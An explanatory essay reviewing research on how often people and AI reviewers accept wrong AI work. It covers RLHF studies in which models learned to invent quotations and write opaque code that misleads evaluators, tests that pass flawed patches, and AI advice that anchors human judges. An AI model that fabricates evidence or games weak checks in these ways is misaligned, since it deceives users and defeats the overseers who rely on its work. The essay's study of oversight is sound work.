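The form of the objections probably explains part of the difference. If someone claims that a lemma fails for n = 2 and shows why, Castillo-Ramirez can check it in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. The GPT-5 checker that experts found to be right 83% of the time also looked only for mistakes with a clear right answer. Whether a simulation "matches" observations is a matter of judgment, so an objection can sound strong even if no one can test it quickly.

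The same approach could help with a misread request. A second AI model reviewing the mailing list could show the manager one customer who has an open account, last bought something thirteen months ago and isn't on the list. She would know at once whether leaving that customer out was a mistake. A page about the definition of "inactive" would help her less, because she might well find it convincing whichever conclusion it reached.

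## Does training on human approval make mistakes harder to spot?

People who think training on human approval makes mistakes harder to spot usually cite two studies. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how many wrong answers people accepted from the same model before and after preference training. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) compared 32 models that had gone through different amounts of training. The first study is the more direct test, but two of its three results come from a set-up in which neither the model nor its judge could usually have known the right answer.

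### The same questions before and after training

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, the model got a question about a passage of nearly 4,000 words, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a short program to solve a puzzle, and the researchers used an average of 34 tests per problem to check whether the program was correct.

The models were small even then: a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for reading and a DeepSeek model of the same size for programming. After teaching them the format with worked examples, the researchers trained them with three different rewards:

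- One reward model for reading had learned from people's judgments of answers and arguments about such passages.
- The other reward model for reading had learned from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare replies from two models and pick the better one.
- For programming, too few human judgments existed to train a reward model, so a program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on two or three simple tests of their own. Passing the two easiest tests matched human verdicts (a correlation of 0.59) almost as well as people matched each other (0.63).

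For the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could look at the passage. For programming, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes and could run the code on their own tests. The researchers dropped candidates who did badly in a warm-up round and paid evaluators more for correct verdicts. Evaluators didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

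The false acceptance rate covers only the questions that both versions got wrong, roughly 100 in each setting. The rate therefore can't rise just because training corrected the errors that were easiest to spot, so a higher rate means the new wrong answers are more persuasive than the old ones.

| | Reading, judgments of similar answers | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
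| False acceptance after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |
| All wrong verdicts before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| All wrong verdicts after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Rise in approval, in percentage points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |

Approval rose in all three settings while accuracy barely changed. In the first, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. They tried just as hard after training, since they still used the full three minutes on reading questions and spent slightly longer on programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71% of evaluators in the first setting, 76% in the second and 90% in the third, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

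### How the wrong answers persuaded people

Both versions of the reading model made up evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing. On a question about free-to-read academic journals, the earlier version defended a wrong answer in general terms. The trained version defended the same answer with invented quotations full of figures about the British, American and Australian economies, and an evaluator agreed with it, mentioning the statistics as a reason.

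The earlier version also contradicted itself at times, arguing for one answer and then choosing the other. After training, its arguments mostly supported a single answer, and their logical gaps were harder to see. Sometimes the trained model quoted real sentences from the passage that didn't support its answer, which is hard to notice in three minutes.

In one programming problem, a clerk sells cinema tickets to a line of people and needs enough change for each of them. The program written before training looked up people further ahead in the line without checking that there were any, and evaluators easily spotted the error. The trained model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious error and passed all five tests that the evaluators wrote.

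Incorrect programs also became harder to read after training, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. In another case, the program written before training passed 58% of the benchmark's tests and the one written after passed only 33%, but people rejected the earlier program because its clear structure let them see that it had missed a condition. They couldn't follow the later program, so they tried three tests, and it passed them all. When code is harder to read, careful reading is less useful for catching the errors that training on tests might leave behind.

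Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs with a probe, a tool that looks for patterns in a model's internal activity. In earlier work, a similar probe had almost perfectly detected flawed code from a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write it when a trigger appeared. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing, possibly because the model's internal activity contained no sign that its programs were wrong.

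In their most useful comparison, reported in an appendix, the researchers trained the same starting models for correctness, rewarding only right answers or programs that passed every test. They then had people judge answers to 160 of the questions. Accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the original training, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the effect.

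The reading result in that comparison is less clear. Because this reward ignored the arguments, they stayed generally unconvincing, and evaluators often answered "unsure." The study counts that as not accepting, so the lower rate partly reflects bad arguments. A user who needed to know why an answer was right would not have been better off. The programming result is stronger evidence because evaluators became more confident and their confidence matched their accuracy better.

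### A judge that never saw the story

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reran the experiment's reading task with the Chatbot Arena reward and again found that reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. Even the starting model that the original team had released chose B on 88.5% of questions.

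The cause was in the training code, which cut each passage to a few hundred words. When Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the cut passages with the full ones, it classified about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the cut versions. The reward model received none of the passage. It was given only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check a quotation.

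The model had two answers to choose from and scored about 52% before training and 50% after it, where guessing gives 50%. It was much like a student debater assigned a side by coin toss, who becomes more persuasive with practice but no more likely to be given the correct side.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the model and the reward model the full passage. They switched to Llama 3.1, a newer model that can read much longer texts, and had it reason before answering. They also told the reward model which quotations matched the passage word for word, which made invented quotations much less useful. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

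They also tested the newer model and instructions with the passage removed again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the improvement. However, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so some of the difference from the original result must come from the model or the instructions. They couldn't afford the runs needed to find out which.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that the flaws were part of the design, because real judges also work with limited information. The team argued that people in a hurry can't check a long article against every argument, and that popular training software commonly cuts texts short. It added that nobody had told the model to deceive people, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deception.

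The critics are right about how the experiment should be described. The original paper calls its method standard, and few readers would have guessed that the reward model wasn't given the passage. A table in the appendix omits the passage from the reward model's inputs, but also from the trained model's. Imitating hurried human judges might be a reason to withhold the passage from the reward model, but it doesn't explain why the model answering the question gets only a fragment.

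The critique doesn't answer the main question either. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows how convincing the remaining 28% of wrong answers were. If the selection argument is right, training should leave fewer errors that are each harder to spot, so a rise in accuracy is compatible with it.

Suppose people had accepted wrong answers at the rates in the original Chatbot Arena setting, 46.7% before training and 70.2% after. Then about 24% of all answers would have been both wrong and accepted before training (0.51 × 46.7%), and about 20% after it (0.28 × 70.2%). Slightly fewer errors would have got past reviewers, even though reviewers would have become much worse at catching each one.

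Two settings remain untested. The other reading setting had the same gaps, and its reward model never saw the passage, even when it was being trained to predict human judgments, so its result is just as doubtful. The programming result is less doubtful. The software cut about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to a few hundred words' worth of text, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. However, the programming reward never came from human approval. The result shows instead that a model trained to pass two easy tests learns to pass the similar tests that people write, and people then trust the program.

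The original reading results are still relevant to judges who lack evidence. A judge that couldn't check facts rewarded better arguments, and those arguments then persuaded people who did have the passage, though only for three minutes. This fits what Lang and colleagues proved about raters who see only part of what happened. A rater who compares two summaries of a contract without opening the contract is in a similar position. It is unclear how often this happens when companies train models, because much of the problem goes away if raters can look things up or the reward model has access to the source.

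### When models stop avoiding questions

Zhou and colleagues studied ten GPT models, ten Llama models and twelve BLOOM models released between 2020 and 2023. They tested them on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a list. Each question came in 15 wordings, which gave about 4.2 million answers. They classed each answer as correct, incorrect or avoidant. Avoidant answers were refusals, excuses and text that didn't answer the question.

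Larger models with more training after pretraining answered more questions correctly. But they also avoided far fewer questions, with GPT-4 avoiding almost none, and often gave wrong answers that seemed sensible instead. Models didn't avoid hard questions much more than easy ones, and they still failed some very easy ones. Users therefore couldn't rely on a model to answer easy questions correctly or to avoid hard ones.

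Reviewers can miss more wrong answers after a model is trained on human feedback simply because the model answers more questions. People often mistake this increase for evidence that the feedback made errors more convincing. Suppose a model gets 30 questions out of 100 right, avoids 50 and gets 20 wrong. After more training, it gets 50 right, avoids 5 and gets 45 wrong. If a reviewer misses 40% of wrong answers both before and after, the number she misses rises from 8 to 18, although no single wrong answer has become harder to spot.

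That is still bad for the reviewer, since a refusal is easy to notice. But it is better evidence that scoring rules reward guessing than that judges select for convincing errors. Zhou and colleagues suggest that later training penalized answers that hedge or seem uncertain.

It is also hard to attribute the change to human approval specifically. The study has nine pairs of models that differ only in whether they had later training, which is the best way to separate the effect of that training from the effect of size. But in six of those pairs, all BLOOM models, the later training used worked examples of many tasks and not human preferences. Only the three Llama 2 pairs included preference training. Much of the "avoidance" before later training was also text that didn't answer the question, so part of the change is that models learned to reply to questions.

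In a second human study, Zhou and colleagues asked people, most of them not experts, to judge whether models' outputs were correct, incorrect or avoidant, or to say they were unsure. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions that people recognize as hard. They missed errors rarely enough to call supervision safe only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are simple to check because someone who can't unscramble a 12-letter word can still see whether a proposed answer uses the right letters. Checking an answer about the largest city within 98 kilometers of a Spanish town, however, means looking it up.

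The main results of that human study show how missed errors vary with difficulty. They are good evidence that people miss errors they can't easily check. Because they don't compare missed errors before and after training, they don't show that training on human approval made those errors harder to catch.

AlphaGalileo's *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable*, a press release about the study, adds that OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still abstained too rarely. Both models came out in 2024. Some newer models abstain far more often, as GPT-5-mini did in the test by Kalai and colleagues.

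### Evidence from later studies

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) studies misleading language rather than missed errors, using several benchmarks to compare a model before and after preference training. After training, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, 48% more than before. In the Marketplace benchmark, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to give a false impression) also became more common. We would expect this from the selection argument. But a response can contain all four kinds of misleading language and still reach the right conclusion, and a reader may recognize empty rhetoric.

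Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model agree more with users' mistaken beliefs. Such agreement matters here because a person who already holds the belief is unlikely to notice the error. They show that the direction of the change depends on whether, among the starting model's answers, agreeing goes with a higher reward. For a small amount of training, a standard approximation gives:

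change in agreement ≈ β × q × (1 − q) × (average reward for agreeing − average reward for disagreeing)

Here q is the share of the starting model's answers that agree with the user, and β measures how strongly training pushes towards high rewards. If the model agrees 20% of the time, β is 0.5 and answers that agree get 1 point more reward on average than those that don't, agreement rises by about 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1, or 8 percentage points.

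The same arithmetic applies to other habits, such as inventing quotations. A reward model that isn't given the passage may score arguments with invented quotations higher, and training then makes such quotations more common. If the reward model can check quotations, it scores those arguments lower, and training makes invented quotations rarer. So whether training on human approval makes errors more convincing depends on what the judge can check.

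Raters may also be less attentive to their choices than this kind of training assumes. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between texts, and 91% of the swaps went unnoticed. This suggests that human approval is a weak signal, but not necessarily a biased one. If raters' mistakes are random, they mostly reduce how much the model learns from the ratings. Training would favor convincing errors only if raters' mistakes tended to favor them.

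In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model 20 times on the same arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. An admitted failure is a visible error, so some versions were far easier to supervise than others with about the same ability. This variation is a reason to be cautious about comparisons based on a single training run.

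The starting model admitted 68% of its failures. After training, the average was 63%, with ten versions above the starting model and ten below. Someone who had trained only one version could have concluded that this training makes models much more candid or much less candid. The human study by Wen and colleagues tested one trained model in each of three settings. All three moved in the same direction, which is reassuring, but two of them shared the same faults.

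None of these later studies compares how often people accept wrong answers from a current model trained on human approval and from the same model trained without it. The most direct tests also used models far weaker than the ones people use now. Stronger models might be more persuasive when they are wrong, or training might do less to make them persuasive, because they can more often earn the reward by being right.

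### An experiment that would settle the question

The comparison with models trained on true correctness is already close to the right design. A better version would train copies of one recent model, each with a different reward. One copy would learn from the approval of raters who see only the request and the output, another from the approval of raters who also have the source material and plenty of time, and a third from true correctness. The researchers would need to repeat each kind of training several times because results can vary so much between runs.

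The tasks would need answers that the researchers know but the raters don't, and some should be too hard for every version of the model. The researchers would then take the tasks that every version failed and group them by difficulty. Reviewers would judge the outputs from these tasks without knowing which version wrote them. The researchers would also mix in correct outputs to measure how often reviewers mark correct work as wrong, and they should count "unsure" as a separate verdict.

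The experiment would need about 400 independent reviews of wrong outputs for each kind of training to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 45% to 55%. It would need more if many reviews covered the same task or training run. Four hundred is several times the number of wrong outputs the original study had in each setting, but collecting that many reviews would not be a large expense for a company that trains such models.

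Another model could also rewrite half of the outputs in a uniform style. If the difference between versions disappeared after rewriting, training on human approval would mainly have taught the model to write more polished prose. If the difference remained, the training would have changed the errors themselves.

Some requests probably also have a meaning that only the requester knows, like "inactive customers" in the mailing list example. More time or more documents wouldn't help raters notice that the model had misread such a request, so these mistakes might be equally hard to spot whichever reward the model was trained on.

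The researchers should also report the share of all tasks that end in an accepted error, because looking only at tasks that every version fails leaves out the mistakes that training has fixed. If reviewers missed errors from the first copy more often than errors from the third, but missed errors from the second no more often than errors from the third, the cause would be that raters lacked evidence, and companies could reduce the problem by giving them better access to it. If reviewers missed errors from all three equally often, something other than training on human approval would be making these mistakes hard to spot.

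## How often do reviewers accept wrong AI work?

In recent experiments, reviewers accepted roughly half of the AI mistakes that had passed a basic check. AI models reviewing code accepted between 45% and 78% of wrong patches, depending on the model and how much work it did. Programmers handed in 61% of the programs in which a coding agent had left a hidden defect. Both results exclude mistakes that a basic test catches, so neither applies to all AI mistakes.

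### What a benchmark's tests let through

Much of the evidence on code comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. For each problem, a coding agent gets the text of an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) and the project's code from before the fix. The agent writes a patch, and the benchmark runs the project's existing tests and the tests the developers added with their own fix. If the patch passes them all, the benchmark counts the issue as resolved without requiring anyone to read the code.

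The developers wrote those tests to confirm that their own fix worked, and had no reason to anticipate every way another fix could go wrong. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, where the task was to add a new way of passing a database password to another program. The new method accepts only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test tries only a password that is already text, so 25 patches that leave out the conversion pass, although they would fail if the password were stored as a number.

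Yu and colleagues strengthened the benchmark's tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for code that the fix affects but the original tests never run. Then it made subtly wrong versions of the developers' fix that still passed the tests, and wrote further tests to catch them. Tests written this way can be too strict, so the researchers also looked for altered patches that do the same job as the fix but fail the new tests, and loosened the tests that rejected them.

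The stricter tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed the original ones (2,184 of 11,041). These patches came from the 30 leading agents on the benchmark's public ranking. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Shen and colleagues counted the published verdicts for all 39 agents and got a similar figure, 18.6% of 14,446 patches.

Both percentages are shares of the accepted patches. The original tests' false acceptance rate, the share of wrong attempts they accepted, is higher. Thirty agents attempted 500 problems each, for a total of 15,000 attempts. The original tests accepted 11,041 of these, so the other 3,959 must have failed. If all of those were wrong, the agents got 6,143 attempts wrong, and the original tests accepted 2,184 of them, or about 36%.

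The top agents on that list date from 2025, and newer ones presumably make fewer errors. But harder problems don't necessarily have better tests. When Yu and colleagues tried their method on 150 problems from the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, they strengthened the tests for a similar share.

### AI reviewers that can run the code

In November 2026, Shen and colleagues had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 Django patches, of which 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each model had the issue text and the project's code with the patch applied, and could run commands and write its own tests. It had no internet access and never saw the developers' fix or the stricter tests. Its instructions were to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

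The reviewers' overall false acceptance rate of 59% depended heavily on the effort setting, which controls how much a model thinks and checks before it answers:

| | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Medium effort | High effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 of 35 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 3 of 35 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 4 of 35 |

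At low effort, Opus gave its verdict without any reasoning in 18 of its 90 reviews. It approved the patch every time, and six of those patches were wrong. More effort helped, but Opus caught only one more wrong patch at high effort than at medium. Even high-effort reviews were cheap, at about 12 cents each with Opus and less than a cent with Haiku.

Opus may also have seen many of these fixes during training, because Django's code is public. When Shen and colleagues gave it only the issue text and asked for the official fix, it reproduced 67% of the changed lines that the issue didn't already contain. At high effort, Opus accepted more of the wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix (57%) than when it could recall only part of it (31%), although we might expect recalling the fix to help it notice when a patch is different. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model that recognizes an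 issue may compare the patch with the fix it remembers and check the code less carefully. That would fit the view that expectations hide errors, but the issues whose fixes it remembers may simply be harder to review.

The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject. Zax Shen develops Trust My Bot, a tool that has an AI model review code before a project accepts it, and a second author belongs to the same company. Their finding that no setting was a strong safeguard does not help sell the tool. However, they changed 11 of the 90 labels after the reviews were in, which lowered the share of wrong patches that Opus accepted at high effort from 55% to 45%. Their conclusions about effort were the same with both sets of labels.

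### Wrong patches and different readings

A reviewer can identify the defect in a wrong patch and still accept it. Of the 290 times the models accepted a wrong patch, they described a specific functional problem in 163, only hedged in 21, and raised no concern in 106. In 111 cases, their comments fully described the defect that made the patch count as wrong.

A reviewer of the password patch, for instance, might notice that it fails when the password is a number, but approve it because the issue doesn't mention numbers. Whether approving it is a mistake depends on what the issue requires. Yu and colleagues say the patch violates the actual requirement, but their summary of the issue doesn't mention passwords that aren't text.

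Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge, for each wrong patch, whether the issue requires the behavior that the failing test checks. Adding up their counts for the three models gives this pattern:

| Does the issue require what the failing test checks? | Wrong patches | Accepted, all reviews | Accepted, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 31% | 22% |
| Unclear | 14 | 56% | 52% |
| No | 32 | 65% | 54% |
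| No test fails | 3 | 56% | 22% |

The last row covers three patches that the researchers judged wrong after comparing them with the official fix.

If we leave out the 32 patches in the "No" row, false acceptance at high effort falls from 48% to 41%, so strict tests explain part of the high rate but not most of it. If we count only the six clear cases, the rate falls to 22%, but that is four acceptances in 18 reviews, too few to rely on. The judge was also one of the models under test. If it interprets an issue's requirements as the reviewers do, it will tend to excuse the patches they accepted.

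A more careful reviewer could catch a patch that breaks a stated requirement. But if the issue doesn't specify how to handle a case, the patch may be a misreading or a reasonable alternative, and the reviewers in this experiment couldn't ask the person who wrote the issue.

Stricter tests don't solve this problem either. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies and technical reports relevant to how researchers decide whether a patch is correct. They warn that a test based on the developers' fix can reject a valid alternative, for example because the test expects a particular message. They also point out that a newly generated test can rest on the same interpretation of the issue that produced the faulty patch. Such a test would pass a misreading, just as the agent's own test passed the misread mailing list.

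### Reviews of text that no test can check

Many software projects now include instruction files, plain-language documents with names like AGENTS.md that tell coding agents how to behave. An agent may act on a wrong line in such a file, and no ordinary test would catch the error, as one might in code.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 2,870 proposed changes to instruction files. Human reviewers had raised 1,962 concerns about these changes that the researchers checked and found valid, for example that a rule was false, out of date or unnecessary. The researchers then gave three AI reviewers (Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code) the same changes and each project's full code. The AI reviewers raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns.

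This doesn't mean that they would have accepted 96% or more of the bad changes. The study measures how many of people's concerns an AI review repeats, so a reviewer that objected to a change for another good reason would get no credit. We also don't know how many of one person's concerns a second person would raise, and that number could be low too. The AI reviewers also couldn't search the web, while the people who checked the concerns could. One faulty rule that Yang and colleagues mention required agents to use a version of the Go programming language that didn't exist at the time, which is hard to know without looking it up.

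Still, these objections probably can't explain a gap that large. On the original changes, people and AI reviewers had also tended to raise different concerns. Completeness and factual correctness made up about 25% of people's concerns and 5% of the AI reviewers', while surface structure made up 3% of people's and 19% of the AI reviewers'. Whether a project needs a certain rule depends on what its maintainers want, which may not be written in the file.

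These rates apply only when somebody reviews the work. About 72% of the changes to instruction files got no substantive review from anyone, human or AI. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) followed agent-written code changes in public projects on GitHub. Among the changes that projects accepted, the share that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for code that people wrote.

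Often, though, the only reviewer is the developer who gave the agent the task. This was true of 40% of agent-written changes, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agarwal and colleagues point out that agent-written code gets either more or less independent review than human code, depending on whether that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. That developer may be better able to catch misreadings of the request, because they know what it meant.

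### Programmers and hidden defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, watched 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, do six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a hidden defect that the provided checks missed in two, and had a defect that the checks caught in the other two. Participants could read, edit and run the code and question the agent, and they knew the checks covered only basic functions.

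The reviewers fixed the hidden defect in 28 of 71 attempts and handed in faulty code in the other 43. In four of those 43, they had noticed the defect but failed to fix it. In 34 of the 43, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

The participants' main difficulty was thinking of the right thing to test. In 65 of the 71 attempts they did some checking beyond what the study required, but much of it couldn't have revealed the defect. In one task, the program had to work out what a member owed, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Only 35 attempts produced evidence that could expose the defect, and in five of those the participants didn't realize what it meant.

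Programming skill seemed to help. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the hidden defects and beginners 17%, though one group had only seven people and the other six. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Attempts that ended in a fix took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for the rest, but some of that time presumably went into the fix itself.

Participants also fixed more hidden defects after feedback. The share they fixed rose from 28% to 51% after the researchers showed them, halfway through, how their first three programs had done, though practice may explain some of the increase. The effect of a warning from the software seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task with a failed check, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of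 the drop is very uncertain.

These defects were mistakes in carrying out the task. The task description stated the requirements, so participants had the information they needed to find the error. When the AI has misread the request, reviewers often lack that information and might do worse.

### How AI advice changes people's judgments

In Dissanayake's experiment, a person checked the AI's work. Reviewers increasingly get an AI's opinion on the work as well. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied how such advice affects people's judgment. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a certain task.

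For each question, three people answered without help. Three others saw up to three possible answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with a short argument for it. Another three worked with Gemini 3 Flash, which split the question into parts and filled in most of the answers. The most common answer in each group counted as that group's answer.

On questions that Sonnet got wrong by itself, people were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with Sonnet's help. Yet their accuracy on all questions hardly changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. Both can be true because Sonnet was right more often than wrong. For every 1,000 questions, the paper's figures work out roughly as follows:

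| | Questions | People right without help | People right with Sonnet's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet right | 653 | 498 | 546 |
| Sonnet wrong | 347 | 127 | 71 |
| All | 1,000 | 625 | 617 |

With Sonnet's help, people gained 48 right answers on questions Sonnet got right and lost 56 on questions it got wrong. Their overall accuracy barely changed, but their review lost over 40% of its value as a way to catch the AI's errors. With Gemini's help, people's overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but their accuracy on questions Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

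Sonnet influenced people's answers, but they couldn't have influenced Sonnet's, because it answered the questions by itself for the comparison. People who saw its suggestions did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were moving towards its answers.

One of the paper's examples shows how this can happen, though the researchers picked it from the cases where advice made the most difference. A chatbot told a user that eating disorders were "statistically less likely" given the user's demographic group, which assumed that the user was a man. When the user asked about this, the chatbot replied that it had no information about the user's gender. All three people without help correctly called the reply deceptive. Three others saw Sonnet's suggestions, which included an argument that the reply was truthful, and two of them called it truthful.

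Including the right answer among the suggestions often didn't help. On questions about deception, when the answer Sonnet rated most likely was wrong but another on the list was right, people who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. The list was in random order and didn't show Sonnet's confidence in each answer, so people weren't just picking the first answer or the one marked most likely. The arguments may have persuaded them, or the wrong answer may already have been tempting.

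The results on robot tasks come closest to a false acceptance rate. People without help wrongly approved about 10% of the unsafe tasks that had detailed instructions. They approved 19% with Sonnet's help and 15% with Gemini's. They also became more accurate on safe tasks, so the advice seems to have made them more likely to approve tasks in general.

These results help separate two explanations for missed errors. People without help correctly answered more than a third of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When people with Sonnet's help missed those same questions, anchoring or too much trust in the machine is a better explanation than shared expectations. People without help also missed the rest of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, so shared expectations or plain difficulty must be the reason for those errors.

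People working without help were also a more independent check on a model than a second model was. Their results had a correlation of about 0.41 with a model's, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini.

The study has several weaknesses. The groups may have differed in other ways, because the researchers collected the three sets of answers in separate rounds and can't show that they assigned people at random. "Sonnet wrong" refers to the answer Sonnet gave alone, which wasn't always the advice people saw. On some factual questions, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they advised people. The effect of help varied widely by task. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness, while Sonnet's help lowered it by 26 points on a set of factual questions.

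Earlier experiments found similar problems with other kinds of AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes one in which Green and Chen (2019) asked people to make pretrial decisions from case files, with or without a risk score from an algorithm. The score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. The book also mentions a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI.

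### Whether it helps to answer first

Shi and colleagues suggest having people answer before they see the AI's answer, which should reduce anchoring, but they didn't test this. They cite Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who found that people over-relied on AI less when steps in the process made them think harder about the problem. They also cite a fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues (2026), in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict.

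The results for people without help suggest how much answering first could achieve. In every 1,000 questions, people who kept to their own answers would be right on 127 of Sonnet's 347 mistakes instead of 71. But they would also be wrong on 155 questions that Sonnet got right. The person would be right in only 45% of these 282 disagreements, so someone would still have to decide which answer to accept.

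Choosing correctly between a person's answer and Sonnet's turned out to be difficult. Always picking the right answer when either had it would raise accuracy to 78%. Shi and colleagues tested several rules for choosing between the two answers, across 260 combinations of questions, advice and ways of measuring the model's confidence. Even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than always going with whichever of the two was more accurate overall.

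So answering first would probably preserve useful disagreements, but it wouldn't resolve them. It should work better where a check can settle them. In code review, a person could write a few test cases from the requirements before opening the agent's code. A programmer who had already worked out that a charge and an equal refund should cancel would have had the test that the billing task needed.

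### Comparisons that are still missing

None of these studies shows how much of reviewers' acceptance of wrong AI work is due to mistakes looking right. To find out, researchers would have to compare how often reviewers accept plausible errors and obvious errors that are equally serious. For example, a bill that should be $100 could come out as $300 or −$100. Both are wrong by $200, but only the negative bill is obviously wrong.

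Dissanayake and colleagues come closest to measuring how often people notice an odd-looking result by themselves. Their participants readily found the defects that failed a check, but a comment alongside the failed check told them what was wrong, and they couldn't move on to the next task until the checks passed. The result therefore shows only that people fix errors when something points them out.

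It is also unclear whether AI mistakes are harder to catch than human ones. Benchmarks like SWE-bench Verified can't answer this, because they use the developers' own fix as the standard, so the human patch counts as correct even though it sometimes isn't. Shen and colleagues looked at the 27 cases in which their AI reviewers had rejected a correct patch, and judged that in 18 the reviewer had pointed out a real defect that the developers' fix has too. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research in which beginners wrote patches that passed the tests they had worked with but failed others.

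In a fair comparison, researchers would give reviewers a mix of AI and human patches for the same issues, without saying who wrote which, and judge both against requirements the requester had confirmed. The Zhou study of people judging AI answers also lacks this comparison, because it didn't include wrong answers from people. A false acceptance rate of 45% or 61% is a good reason to distrust a single review, but until someone runs such a comparison, we won't know whether reviewers would accept a human colleague's mistakes at a different rate.

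## Are literal mistakes easier to catch than misread intentions?

Literal mistakes are probably easier to catch on average, but the evidence is indirect and there are many exceptions. Computers carry out instructions exactly, so when an instruction doesn't fit the situation, the mismatch often shows. A program crashes if it looks for a column that isn't in the data, and a search for a status that no record has returns nothing. If someone asks an agent only for the cheapest flight from Boston to Chicago, the agent might pick one with two overnight stops. Anyone can see this is a bad answer without knowing who asked, because hardly anyone wants to spend three days getting to Chicago.

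A misreading usually gives no such signal, because its output would suit many other people who might have made the same request.

### Exceptions in both directions

Literal mistakes can be hard to notice. Suppose a shop owner asks for the average delivery time of the last 1,000 orders. 900 of them arrived after an average of 4 days, and the other 100 are still on their way but listed in the database as 0 days. An agent that averages the whole column gets 3.6 days. It has followed the request word for word, but its answer understates how long customers wait. The mistake is easy to miss because 3.6 days is an ordinary delivery time.

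Some misreadings are obvious. The developer in Tang and colleagues' study who got endless scrolling instead of pagination soon noticed, and mathematicians spotted many of the misread Erdős problems because the misreading had made the problems trivial.

In all these cases, people notice the error if the output conflicts with something they know. Literal failures often conflict with common knowledge, while misreadings mostly conflict with an intention that only the requester knows. This is a good reason to expect reviewers to catch literal failures more often, but we can't infer from it how much more often. Anecdotes are a poor guide too, because people only tell stories about the literal failures that somebody noticed.

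### A test with a missing column

Jamie Twiss, who runs the credit-analytics company Carrington Labs, described a small test in *AI Coding Assistants Are Getting Worse*, published by IEEE Spectrum in January 2026. A short Python program loaded a table and tried to add 1 to every value in a column called "index_value". The table had no such column, so Python stopped with an error message naming the missing column. Twiss sent the error to nine versions of ChatGPT, ten times each, and asked them to fix it, returning only finished code without commentary. No code could fix the problem, because the data was missing. The best a model could do was point this out or help Twiss find the cause.

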